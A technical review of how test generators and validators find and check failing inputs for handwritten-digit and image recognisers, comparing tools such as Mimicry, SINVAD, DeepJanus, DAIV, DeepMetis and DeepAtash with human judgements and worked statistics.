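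| | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saw some digit (validity) | 0.965 | 0.790 | 0.830 |
| People saw the original digit (label preservation) | 0.460 | 0.360 | 0.690 |
| People saw the rival digit | 0.422 | 0.268 | 0.090 |
| Seconds per 15,000 queries | 79 | 3 | 4 |

Mimicry's images were more readable than SINVAD's, and people more often saw the original or the rival digit in them. This suggests that StyleGAN produces cleaner intermediate shapes between the two digits than SINVAD's VAE does, although the sample is small.

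Mimicry was not significantly better than SINVAD at reaching the boundary on MNIST (p = 0.283), though it had a clear advantage on more complex images such as colour photographs. It did not reach a wider range of rival digits on MNIST either. One-sided tests gave p-values of 0.986 against SINVAD and 0.998 against DeepJanus, so close to 1 that the older tools probably covered more. Weißl and colleagues point out that wide coverage isn't always desirable, since some pairs of digits have no meaningful boundary between them.

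Mimicry's images are more readable but take much longer to generate. At these speeds, Mimicry would need more than two hours to produce 100 boundary images, while SINVAD would need less than six minutes. Mimicry's generator has 21 million adjustable weights, compared with 4 million in SINVAD's. For MNIST, a tester who has people available to discard bad images might reasonably prefer SINVAD, while one with little time for human checks might prefer to wait for Mimicry.

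### Why a boundary image need not keep its label

Label preservation, the share of people who still see the original digit in a generated image, is a misleading measure of success for a tool that looks for boundaries between digits. Suppose a recogniser agreed perfectly with people about every digit. If it scored an image generated from a 5 as 50% "5" and 50% "6", half of people would see a 5 and half would see a 6. The ideal label preservation would be 0.5, and the image would expose no error.

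Mimicry's figures of 0.46 and 0.42 are close to this even split. The recogniser's boundaries may therefore be close to the human ones, but averages can't establish this. People might have read half of the images as clear examples of the original digit and the other half as clear examples of the rival. The recogniser's output would then have been ambiguous for digits that everyone could read, which is a weakness. Kang and colleagues' confusion score avoids this problem because it compares one person's two ratings of the same image.

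DeepJanus's figures of 0.69 and 0.09 are far from an even split, so its images are more likely to expose real errors. With any of these tools, a tester should separate real errors from images that people also find ambiguous.

### Pulling vectors towards the average

StyleGAN has a simple control, called truncation, that makes its images more typical. It moves each intermediate vector *w* towards the average vector *w̄*:

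*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

ψ multiplies each value's distance from the average, so a ψ of 1 changes nothing. With ψ at 0.6, a value of 1.2 with an average of 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8. Values near the average are common in training, so the generator usually produces good images from them, but the images become more alike as the values move closer to the average.

Merabishvili and colleagues tested truncation on a generator based on Mimicry. For each seed, the program mixed in a rival digit and used a binary search to find the smallest amount that changed the recogniser's label. It ran until it had 25 failing images that met the SSIM and L2 limits. Two people then judged whether each image was a valid example of the original digit, and settled disagreements by discussion. These are some of the MNIST results:

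| | Seeds tried | Images accepted | Average LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 504 | 11 of 25 | 0.194 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 461 | 16 of 25 | 0.215 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 of 25 | 0.143 |
| Adaptive | 161 | 15 of 25 | 0.252 |

The adaptive scheme starts every seed at ψ = 1 and lowers the value only until the image becomes acceptable. It needed about 11 seeds per accepted image, compared with 23 at ψ = 0.6 and 46 without truncation. Its accepted images were also the most varied, probably because it didn't change seeds that already gave acceptable images. Twelve of its 15 accepted images came from seeds that the program would otherwise have thrown away.

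These counts are small. The 95% interval is roughly 27% to 63% for 11 of 25 and 61% to 91% for 20 of 25, so moderate truncation probably helps. But 0.6 was the best of six settings, and picking the best result tends to exaggerate the benefit. The data can't show that 0.6 is better than 0.5, or how the adaptive scheme's acceptance rate compares with either extreme. The scheme's saving in seeds is clearer, at least in this one experiment.

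Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ without mixing in another digit. The program stopped as soon as the recogniser's label changed, and people accepted 19 of 25 images. One image that people couldn't read at ψ = 1 became readable at 0.55, where the recogniser also began to misread it. Moving towards the average can therefore turn a meaningless result into a useful one. But it also moves the search away from unusual handwriting, where a recogniser with 99% accuracy is most likely to have problems.

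### Diffusion models

Diffusion models can generate detailed photographs better than the VAEs and GANs in earlier test generators, but they are slow. Using one in an evolutionary search is especially slow because the search has to generate an image for every candidate. GIFTbench, for example, evolves the latent noise of a diffusion model.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weißl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which replaces the evolutionary search with gradients. HyNeA leaves the diffusion model unchanged and attaches a hypernetwork, a second network that modifies the diffusion model's intermediate results. After generating an image, HyNeA calculates how to change each hypernetwork weight to move the recogniser towards a chosen wrong label while changing the image as little as possible. It then adjusts the weights and generates the image again.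 The process starts afresh for every test image, so HyNeA doesn't need a collection of known failures to learn from.

On ten classes of ImageNet photographs, HyNeA needed about 25 recogniser queries per failure against one network, while Mimicry needed about 2,500. Their times were much closer, at 94 seconds for HyNeA and 109 for Mimicry, because calculating gradients through a diffusion model is slow. In a survey with 20 valid responses, people saw the original object in 79% of HyNeA's images, 46% of GIFTbench's and 29% of Mimicry's. The comparison used HyNeA's objectives for Mimicry too, so it doesn't show how well Mimicry performs at its original task of finding boundaries.

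HyNeA's experiments covered photographs of objects, faces and driving scenes, but no digits. Its main advantage may matter less for MNIST, where a VAE can already generate a convincing digit in about a millisecond. Using gradients could still help, since SINVAD's fitness function gives no guidance until the label changes. But HyNeA needs access to the recogniser's internal calculations, whereas SINVAD and Mimicry need only its output.

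### What the generator has not learned

A latent search can find only digits that its generator can produce. A VAE may even change the seed image when encoding and decoding it. When Kang and colleagues encoded and decoded an unusual 7 using several small latent spaces, the result was a 3, a 9 or a 4, depending on the model. Larger latent spaces preserved more detail. For MNIST, they found that the size made little difference as long as the latent vector had at least ten numbers and no more than the image had pixels.

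A tester can check for this problem before starting a search by encoding and decoding the whole test set. If an image decodes to a different digit, the search is unlikely to explore that image's style. A GAN without an encoder doesn't allow such a direct check, so the styles it omits are harder to notice.

Random sampling also suggests that generators leave out difficult handwriting. In Byun and Rayadurgam's experiment, the recogniser misread 0.85% of real validation digits but only 0.33% of generated ones, and a third of the failures on generated digits were not valid. The generated digits were therefore easier on average. The gap may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the generator's algorithm doesn't count failures that are very close to earlier ones.

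The missing styles are likely to matter most. SINVAD, Mimicry and Byun and colleagues' generator were all trained on MNIST, like the recognisers they tested. If the training set contains few examples of a style, the recogniser is more likely to misread it and the generator is less likely to draw it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a face dataset with few people from one ethnic group. A VAE trained on it would rarely generate such faces, so a search could easily miss the recogniser's poor performance on them.

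Making the images more plausible can narrow the search further. The plausibility term in Byun and colleagues' objective favours vectors near the centre of the latent space, and truncation moves vectors towards the average. Both can remove meaningless shapes, but neither distinguishes them from legible digits in rare styles.

Training the generator on more varied handwriting than the recogniser has seen would address the cause more directly. EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images of each digit, is an obvious candidate, but it draws on the same American archives as MNIST. A tester would need to collect new samples to cover styles common in other countries. Those samples could also serve as ordinary test images, labelled by the people who wrote them.

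## Checking that failing images still show the intended digit

A reported failure is real only if people still see the expected digit in the image. Researchers check this by asking people or by using a validator, a program that tests whether an image resembles the training data. The two methods often produce different results.

### How an autoencoder judges an image

The best-known validators for MNIST use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the recogniser. The validator encodes and decodes an image, then compares the result with the original. Because the VAE was trained only on MNIST digits, it usually rebuilds similar digits accurately and other kinds of image badly.

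A simple measure of the difference between an image *x* and its reconstruction *x*′ is the mean squared error:

d(*x*, *x*′) = (1/784) × Σ (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)²

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the VAE reconstructs an image of a 5 with a mean squared error of 0.01. Adding 0.2 to every background pixel turns the background grey. If the VAE still outputs the same 5 on a black background, each background pixel has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. If the background covers 80% of the image, the mean squared error rises to about 0.04, four times its original value, although people can still read the 5.

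### Two ways to set the threshold

Dola and colleagues built the validator now known as DAIV (distribution-aware input validation) for their 2021 study of pixel-based generators. DAIV uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose decoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, and calculates how probable the original image is under those values. A high probability means that the VAE can reproduce the image faithfully. DAIV needs a threshold to separate acceptable images from the rest.

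DAIV sets its threshold with the help of anomalies, a second set of images that are clearly not digits. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues used FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted images that are digits, and recall is the share of digits that DAIV accepts. For example, given 100 digits and 100 pictures of clothing, a threshold that accepts 98 digits and 2 pictures of clothing has a precision and recall of 0.98, so its F-measure, the harmonic mean of the two, is also 0.98. A stricter threshold that accepts 90 digits and no clothing has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.90, so its F-measure is about 0.95. DAIV would use the first threshold because its F-measure is higher. On the real data, the best threshold reached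 an F-measure of 0.99.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle to warn when a self-driving car meets unfamiliar conditions. SelfOracle needs no examples of anomalies to set its threshold. It fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive values with a long tail on the right, to the reconstruction errors of ordinary training images. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, ε, and SelfOracle sets the threshold at the error that only a share ε of the fitted distribution exceeds.

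In one driving example, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392 ≈ 0.038. The threshold is about 0.065 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 0.086 for 0.01%. Lowering the false-alarm rate rejects fewer ordinary images but accepts more strange ones, and SelfOracle has no examples of strange images from which to estimate how many. DAIV has such examples, but its threshold depends on which ones the tester picks.

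### What DAIV rejected

Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that combines symbolic reasoning about a network with runs on actual images. They tested four MNIST networks with accuracies of about 99%.

| Tool and type of change | Images that DAIV rejected |
|---|---|
| DeepXplore, occlusion | More than 90% on every network |
| DeepXplore, light | 94% and 63% on two networks, under 1% on the others |
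| DeepXplore, blackout | Under 1% on every network |
| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% on three networks, under 1% on the fourth |
| DeepConcolic | All images on every network |

They then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a different kind of generative model that estimates an image's probability directly. It separated digits from clothing just as well, with an F-measure of 0.99, but it rejected every DLFuzz image for MNIST, including those for the network where DAIV had rejected fewer than 1%. A validator's ability to separate digits from clothing is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will accept a slightly altered digit.

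The rejected images also raised neuron coverage in one small network, from 69% with 100 accepted DeepXplore images to 81% with 100 rejected images added.

Dola and colleagues addressed this by adding the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective, so the search follows a gradient towards familiar-looking images as well as towards failures. From 200 seeds on each of the four networks, the combined search found 191 failures that DAIV accepted, compared with 36 for ordinary DeepXplore. The running time per accepted failure fell from almost ten minutes to about a minute and a half. However, the search and the validity check used the same VAE, so these numbers don't show that people would find the images easier to read.

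### What people could read

Riccio and Tonella asked people whether failing images still showed the intended digit. They generated 100 failing images with each of five tools, always starting from a 5 and testing the same LeNet recogniser. The tools were DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations, which alters the output of a generative model's early layers.

Two crowdworkers saw each image and chose one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit". Every survey mixed images from all the tools and included an obvious digit as an attention check. Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if both people chose a digit and as invalid if neither did. They left out images for which only one person chose a digit.

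Multiplying the share of valid images by the share of those that keep their label gives the share of true failures. The last two columns show this calculation:

| Tool | Valid | Label-preserving, among valid images | True failures, without disputed images | True failures per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 74% | 69 |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98 |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 58% | 56 |
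| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 53% | 50 |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 93% | 89 |

For DeepXplore, the assessors disagreed about the validity of 7 images and agreed that 75 of the other 93 (81%) were valid. If 92% of those 75 still showed a 5, there were 69 true failures. The last column counts the 7 disputed images as unconfirmed. Its figures may still be slightly too high, because the label-preservation percentages also leave out disputed images.

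The tools produced unusable failures for different reasons. DeepXplore's main problem was illegible images, because its lighting change turned some seeds almost completely white or black. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations almost always produced a readable digit, but it was often no longer a 5.

### Readable digits that validators rejected

Riccio and Tonella also ran DAIV and SelfOracle on these images. They set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%, so it should have rejected about one ordinary digit in 10,000.

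| Tool | Images people could read | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle | Images people could not read | Rejected by either validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 75 | 65 | 60 | 18 | 0 |
| DLFuzz | 99 | 59 | 0 | 0 | – |
| SINVAD | 96 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Feature Perturbations | 93 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepJanus | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

On DeepXplore's images, both validators rejected most of the readable digits and accepted all 18 unreadable images. They rejected the readable digits because a faint grey background raises the reconstruction error, as in the example above. The unreadable images may have passed because some were nearly black, and a VAE trained on mostly black images can reconstruct those easily.

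Across the five tools, DAIV matched human judgements on 67% of the images and SelfOracle on 83%. A program that accepted every image would have matched them on 96%, since people rejected only 19 of the 478 undisputed images. For these five tools, filtering with either validator would have thrown away good tests without removing any bad ones. Filtering might still help with a generator that produces many images of static.

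The published counts for DLFuzz are inconsistent. In one table, SelfOracle accepts 85% of its images, but in another it accepts all 99 on which the assessors agreed. The number of readable DLFuzz images that SelfOracle rejected could therefore be about 14 instead of 0, which would not change the overall conclusion.

These results also change how to interpret Dola and colleagues' figures. DAIV rejected more than a third of DLFuzz's images on most networks, but people could read nearly all of the DLFuzz images they were shown. Riccio and Tonella suggest also training validators on slightly noisy images, so that the validators don't reject digits because of harmless noise.

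Validators trained on photographs can instead accept invalid images. On ImageNet, both DAIV and SelfOracle accepted every image, including four SINVAD images that people agreed showed no real object. Photographs contain so many textures and shapes that a VAE trained on them can rebuild almost any picture.

A more recent validator, described by Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including SSIM and a VAE's reconstruction error. A small classifier learns from these measures which alterations people accept. When its confidence is low, a person judges a few images and the classifier retrains on the answers. In experiments that did not include digits, it averaged 97% accuracy on photographs of power lines with simulated weather and on a public image collection. Given the same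 amount of human labelling, it was clearly more accurate than a threshold on the VAE's error alone.

### Why resembling MNIST does not protect the label

Even a perfect test of resemblance to MNIST would fail to detect a changed label. If a search turns a 5 into a neat 6, the result looks like a training image, so a validator should accept it. In Riccio and Tonella's study, SelfOracle accepted every SINVAD image, although about 42% of the valid ones no longer showed a 5.

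Ambiguous digits are also hard for an autoencoder to detect. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) made images that combine features of two digits, such as a shape that could be a 0 or a 7. They measured how well various scores separate different kinds of problem image from normal MNIST digits, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

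| Score | Clothing | Adversarial digits | Ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Distance-based surprise (DSA) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Spread of the recogniser's softmax scores | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The training data in this experiment deliberately included ambiguous digits, so they were familiar to the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on ordinary MNIST might score somewhat higher than 0.62. The softmax scores did very well, but a tester can't simply use them to filter failures, because searches for boundary images deliberately make the recogniser uncertain. Its uncertainty therefore can't show whether people would be uncertain too, and filtering on it could remove the errors the tester wants to find.

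Some newer tools check the label directly. *VLTest* (2026) tests models that take images and text together, and uses another such model as a judge. The judge receives the seed, its correct answer and the altered input, then classifies the expected answer as preserved or changed, classifies the input as invalid, or abstains. It doesn't receive the tested model's output, so that output can't influence the expected answer. The same procedure would suit digits, but testers would first need to check its accuracy on borderline handwriting against people's judgements.

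Human checks remain common for MNIST. *XMutant* (2025), for example, uses SelfOracle to assess the validity of 200 failing images and also asks people whether each shows a digit and whether it is the intended one.

### Failures from three generative models

GIFTbench, the test generator in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, runs the same evolutionary search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, so the differences between their results come mainly from the models rather than the search algorithm.

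The search minimises the confidence margin and stops at the first failure. It mutates a latent vector *z* by adding random noise to all its numbers:

*z*′ = *z* + δ × ε

Here ε is a list of draws from a standard normal distribution and δ sets the size of the change. In the "low" setting, δ starts at one ten-thousandth of the range of values seen in the model's latent vectors, and in the "high" setting at one thousandth. If the best margin does not change in a generation, the search doubles δ. The search also keeps every latent value within the generative model's normal range.

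Each model supplied 100 seeds, and the search used those that the recogniser classified correctly. Two people judged every failing image. The results for MNIST with high mutations were:

| | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified seeds | 99 | 99 | 87 |
| Reported failures | 99 | 96 | 87 |
| Valid failures | 73 | 67 | 35 |
| True failures (valid and label-preserving) | 36 | 42 | 12 |
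| True failures as a share of reported failures | 36% | 44% | 14% |

Of the 282 failures the models produced, only 90 (32%) were true failures. The 95% intervals for this share are roughly 28% to 46% for the VAE, 34% to 54% for the GAN and 8% to 23% for the diffusion model. The VAE and GAN intervals overlap too much to tell which model is better, but the diffusion model did clearly worse than both.

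Image generation took roughly 1 second per true failure with the VAE, 4 seconds with the GAN and more than an hour with the diffusion model, which took almost a second to generate each image. Counting only reported failures, including false ones, would give a misleading impression of the diffusion model. It produced a reported failure from every usable seed and needed the fewest generations, an average of 27 compared with 63 for the VAE and 107 for the GAN.

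The diffusion model was first trained on colour photographs and then only briefly on MNIST, which may explain its poor digits. It did much better on ImageNet photographs of pizza, where 63 of the 73 reported failures were true failures.

The low setting produced far fewer failures: 4 from the VAE (2 true), 8 from the GAN (5 true) and 44 from the diffusion model (6 true). The researchers saw no clear evidence that larger mutations harmed validity or label preservation. The diffusion model's share of true failures was about 14% in both settings, while the VAE and GAN found too few failures to compare. The two settings differ only in their starting step, and the search can double that step repeatedly, so a run that starts with tiny mutations may end far from its seed.

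### Why the two studies differ on validity

People judged 100% of SINVAD's images valid in Riccio and Tonella's study but only 74% of the VAE images from GIFTbench, although both tools search a VAE's latent space. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted disputed images.

Riccio and Tonella removed disputed images from the calculation. SINVAD had 96 undisputed images, all valid, so its validity was 96/96 = 100%. The GIFTbench study kept disputed images in the total but did not count them as valid. The VAE's validity was 73/99 = 73.7%, and the other 26 images include disputed images and images that both people rejected.

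Under the GIFTbench rule, SINVAD's validity would be 96%, and DeepXplore's would drop from 81% to 75%. The reverse calculation isn't possible because the GIFTbench results don't separate the disputed images from the others among the 26. Removing the disputed images would give the VAE a validity between 74%, if none of the 26 were disputed, and 100%, if all were.

The gap between SINVAD and the GIFTbench VAE is still 22 percentage points when disputed images are counted in the same way, so either the images or the people's standards must have differed. SINVAD's search normally moves back towards the seed after finding a failure, while GIFTbench has no objective that keeps an image close to its seed. GIFTbench also tested a different recogniser, with 99.46% accuracy, and a search may have to distort a digit further to make a more accurate recogniser fail. Riccio and Tonella used only 5s, which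 may be easier or harder to keep readable than other digits.

The same counting problem affects label preservation. In the GIFTbench study, 36 of all 73 valid VAE images (49%) preserved their label. Riccio and Tonella's 58% for SINVAD excludes disputed images, so the two tools may be closer or further apart than these percentages suggest. It would be fairer to compare true failures per 100 reported failures, counting every disputed image as unconfirmed.

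### Moving away from the seed

The tools that change a digit least produce the highest proportion of true failures. DLFuzz had about 98 true failures per 100 images and DeepJanus about 89, while tools that search a latent space had between 14 and 56. DeepXplore doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its pixel changes can be strong enough to hide the digit. Neither study measured how far each image had moved from its seed, so we can compare types of tool but can't establish a precise relationship with distance.

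In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) varied how far MNIST images could be changed and looked for small changes that would make people see a different digit. Their program found the most similar image of another digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to line it up with the original, and copied across as much of the difference as the limit allowed. A change counted as successful if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label.

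| Limit on the change to any pixel (L∞) | Success of automatic changes | Success of changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 more than tripled how often the changes made by hand altered the digit. These changes were designed to do this, so an ordinary search would do it less often. But the results show what each limit allows, and a search can lower the confidence margin by changing the digit.

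Changing the digit can also hide an error. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same label for 87% of test images under any change within the 0.4 limit. It agreed with people on only 12% of the images changed by hand, because it kept the old label after the digit had changed. A test generator that assumes the seed's label would have counted those wrong answers as correct, so checking only the reported failures misses some of the recogniser's errors.

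A better distance measure would reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect recogniser. If a measure always placed two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits, a program could store one example of each digit and give every new image the label of the nearest example. That program would always agree with people, so it would be a perfect recogniser.

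A tester can combine the variety of latent searches with the more reliable labels of pixel searches. Riccio and Tonella suggest creating new digits with a generative model, keeping the valid ones, and applying faint pixel changes to them. Someone would still need to check the new digits' labels, but each checked digit could seed many tests.

### Discounting a failure count

A reported failure count can be corrected with a simple formula:

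estimated true failures = reported failures × share valid × share label-preserving among valid images

Using the GIFTbench figures, about 440 of 1,000 reported failures would be true ones for the GAN (1,000 × 0.70 × 0.63), and about 140 for the diffusion model. Such published shares are only a rough guide, because they depend on the recogniser as well as the generator. In the DeepJanus experiment with a strong and a weak network, people saw the seed's digit in 77% of the strong network's failing images and 91% of the weak network's. The failure count should therefore usually be reduced more for a better recogniser.

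Checking a random sample from each run is safer. Suppose tool A reports 1,000 failures and tool B reports 450. People check 100 failing images from each and confirm that 40 from A and 95 from B still show the intended digit.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 1,000 | 450 |
| Confirmed in a sample of 100 | 40 | 95 |
| Estimated true failures | 400 | 428 |
| 95% interval | 310 to 500 | 400 to 440 |

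Tool A reports more than twice as many failures, but the sample provides no evidence that it found more real errors. It also leaves developers far more false failures to sort through. The sample must be random, because choosing the clearest or most confident failures would make the estimate of real errors too high.

### When people disagree

Some images have no single correct label, so researchers should report disputed images separately instead of dropping them. In their survey on photographs, Weißl and colleagues gave people an "Unsure" option and published the share of unsure answers alongside label preservation. Readers can then calculate the result with or without the disputed images.

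Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, show how often people can disagree about a digit. They used a diffusion model to generate digits near the decision boundaries of neural networks, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images, about six per image. The answers clearly varied for more than half of the images. All of the participants had passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the variation.

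Two assessors per image are too few to detect ambiguous images reliably. Suppose 70% of people would read an image as a 5 and 30% as a 6. Two randomly chosen people would both see a 5 with probability 0.7² = 0.49, both see a 6 with probability 0.09, and disagree with probability 0.42. A study with two assessors would therefore record the image as a clear 5 about half the time. Requiring four assessors to agree would lower that probability to 0.7⁴ = 0.24.

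Asking more people about every image is expensive, but a program can help choose which images need the extra answers. Wei and colleagues retrained several recognisers on the human responses. For one of them, the correlation between its uncertainty and the variation in people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74. A tester could use such a network to send the failing images it is most uncertain about to several people and the clearer ones to one or two.

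## What failures reveal and what retraining changes

If people confirm that a failing image still shows a 5, the recogniser's error is real, but its cause is still unknown. The error may be an accident of one training run, since every network starts from random weights. It may also be that the training data contains too few 5s of that style, in which case any network trained on that data is likely to misread the image.

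### Retrained copies and other networks

A tester can separate these cases by training several copies of the network from different random weights and giving them all the same image. Together with a human check, this has four possible outcomes:

| | Most copies also misread the image | Most copies read it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on the expected digit | Probably a gap in the training data or a limit of the network's design | Probably an accident of one training run |
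| People disagree about the digit | Probably an ambiguous digit | A borderline image that tells the tester little |

Recurrence alone can't distinguish a fault from ambiguous handwriting, because a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 is hard for every network.

Ordinary MNIST networks share many of their weaknesses to pixel changes. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, calculated harmful changes for a substitute network and scaled each one until a second network with 99.1% accuracy made an error. The median change was 0.08 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, no larger than with attacks aimed directly at the second network. Changes this small leave the digit legible, so the shared failures are real errors.

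How well failures transfer between networks also depends on how the networks were trained. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compares an ordinary MNIST network with two networks trained to resist attacks. Images made to fool a retrained copy of a network tended to work best on the network trained by the same method. Images made to fool the two resistant networks transferred poorly to the ordinary one. A failure that recurs only among copies trained in the same way may therefore come from the training method as well as the data.

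### DeepMetis: images that expose known damage

The underlying fault is unknown for most failures. *DeepMetis* avoids this problem by starting from deliberately damaged networks. It searches for digits that the original network classifies correctly and the damaged copies misclassify.

DeepCrime is a program that damages neural networks by imitating real mistakes in building them, such as wrong labels, missing training data or too little training. Two runs of the same training code produce slightly different networks, so a small drop in accuracy could be due to chance. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the damaged version 20 times each. It counts the damage as detected only if their accuracies on the test set differ significantly (p < 0.05) and by at least half a standard deviation.

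DeepMetis uses the same redrawn outlines as DeepJanus and adds up the results from several damaged copies:

f(*x*) = e₁(*x*) + e₂(*x*) + … + e₅(*x*)

Here eⱼ is copy *j*'s confidence margin if it classifies the image correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The search minimises the sum. If two of the five copies misclassify an image and the others have margins of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is −1.0. If a mutation then makes a third copy fail and leaves margins of 0.5 and 0.2, the sum drops to −2.3. With only one damaged copy, the score would stay at −1 once that copy failed and wouldn't show whether other copies fail too.

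The MNIST test set already detected all the damage that DeepCrime could introduce, so the researchers had to weaken it. They removed every image that the network classified with a confidence below 1, which left 4,813 easy ones. This reduced set missed serious damage, including a network trained without 90% of its data. The score in the table is roughly the share of detectable damage that a test set catches:

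| Test set | Handwritten digits | Direction of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened set | 2% | 29% |
| With images from DeepMetis, one damaged copy | 86% | 40% |
| With images from DeepMetis, five damaged copies | 89% | 68% |
| With images from DeepJanus | 61% | 33% |
| With images from DLFuzz | 85% | – |

The second task is to estimate where a person is looking from a small picture of an eye. The reported average gain of 63 percentage points is the mean of 87 and 39. For digits, five copies were little better than one and took 22 minutes instead of 6, but for gaze they made a large difference. DeepMetis needed 19 new digits on average, compared with 91 for DLFuzz, so people would have far fewer labels to check.

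The 63-point gain depends on the starting set being weak. A tester with the full MNIST test set would have gained nothing on these faults. The result is more relevant to a project whose test set contains mostly easy cases.

The researchers also ran a leave-one-out test, which is closer to practice because the fault is unknown in advance. They held back one kind of damage, generated images for the others, and checked whether those images detected it. The images did so in 82% of runs across both tasks, and in 90% for digits. Ten of the 13 kinds of damage to the digit network were detected in every run. One, a different way of choosing the first layer's starting weights, was detected in only one run out of ten, probably because it barely harmed the network.

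This is good evidence that the images are useful beyond the faults they were made for, but it doesn't show that they can identify a fault. Any weaker network is likely to misread a digit close to the original network's decision boundary, whatever is wrong with that weaker network. Similarly, when the researchers ran DeepJanus on the damaged networks, the original almost always misread the failing images too. A tester can therefore learn little about the damage from a failure in a damaged network without also trying the image on a sound copy.

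### DeepAtash: failures with chosen traits

The feature maps described earlier show which combinations of traits tend to go with failure, but some of their cells contain few images or none. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) presents a tool that concentrates on one cell. A developer might use it after noticing that customers often write thin, left-leaning 5s, which are rare in the training data.

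DeepAtash's main version has three objectives: a short distance to the target cell, a low confidence margin, and a large distance from images already in the archive. It measures the first as the number of cells between an image and the target:

distance = Σ ⌈gap between the image's trait value and the target range / width of the range⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and the sum runs over the traits. If the target is 40 to 50 light pixels and a slope of 0.2 to 0.4, an image with 75 light pixels and a slope of −0.1 is ⌈25/10⌉ + ⌈0.3/0.2⌉ = 3 + 2 = 5 cells away.

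For the third objective, Zohdinasab and colleagues compared three ways to measure the distance between images: raw pixels, an autoencoder's latent vectors, and heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the network's decision. Latent vectors worked best overall, and heatmaps did worst.

They then compared DeepAtash with DeepHyperion on nine target cells, with ten one-hour runs each. All seeds were 5s. These are the average numbers of failures per run:

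| Target cell on the earlier map | DeepAtash, in the cell | DeepHyperion, in the cell | DeepAtash, in or next to it | DeepHyperion, in or next to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of images failed | 21.2 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 23.2 |
| At most 80% failed | 13.3 | 1.6 | 31.0 | 16.5 |
| No images | 13.4 | 0 | 35.2 | 11.1 |

DeepAtash's advantage is unsurprising, since DeepHyperion spreads its hour of searching over the whole map. The last row is more informative because DeepAtash found failures in cells that DeepHyperion never reached, which shows that those combinations of traits were possible. DeepAtash still had trouble with some targets. In one cell defined by slant and breaks in the stroke, it averaged 1.2 failures, compared with 2.4 for DeepHyperion.

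### What fine-tuning improved

Zohdinasab and colleagues fine-tuned the network (continued training it from its existing weights) on the original training data mixed with half of the images from DeepAtash. They trained it for six more passes and tested it on the other half of the DeepAtash images.

| Traits of the target cells | Targeted images, before | Targeted images, after | MNIST test set, before | MNIST test set, after |
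|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity and boldness | 0% | 99.92% | 99.11% | 99.23% |
| Discontinuity and rotation | 0% | 99.65% | 99.11% | 99.24% |
| Rotation and boldness | 0% | 99.02% | 99.11% | 99.23% |

The starting accuracy is 0% because DeepAtash keeps only failures. The rise to 99% shows that the network could easily learn to label these images, but it may not have learned to recognise digits in this style. Every targeted image was a 5, so the network could do well by labelling any unusual thin or slanted outline as a 5. The redrawn digits also have sharper edges than real ones, which might be another clue. A better test would include thin, left-leaning 3s and 6s, preferably written by people.

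After fine-tuning, the network classified 12 or 13 more of the 10,000 original test images correctly. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that the new images helped the network to generalise, but DeepAtash took its seeds from the 5s in the same test set and kept each new image within a Euclidean distance of 2 of its seed. Fine-tuning therefore gave the network slightly altered copies of some test images, with their labels. The comparison also lacks a network trained for six more passes without the new images. The results do show that fine-tuning did not noticeably harm performance on ordinary digits.

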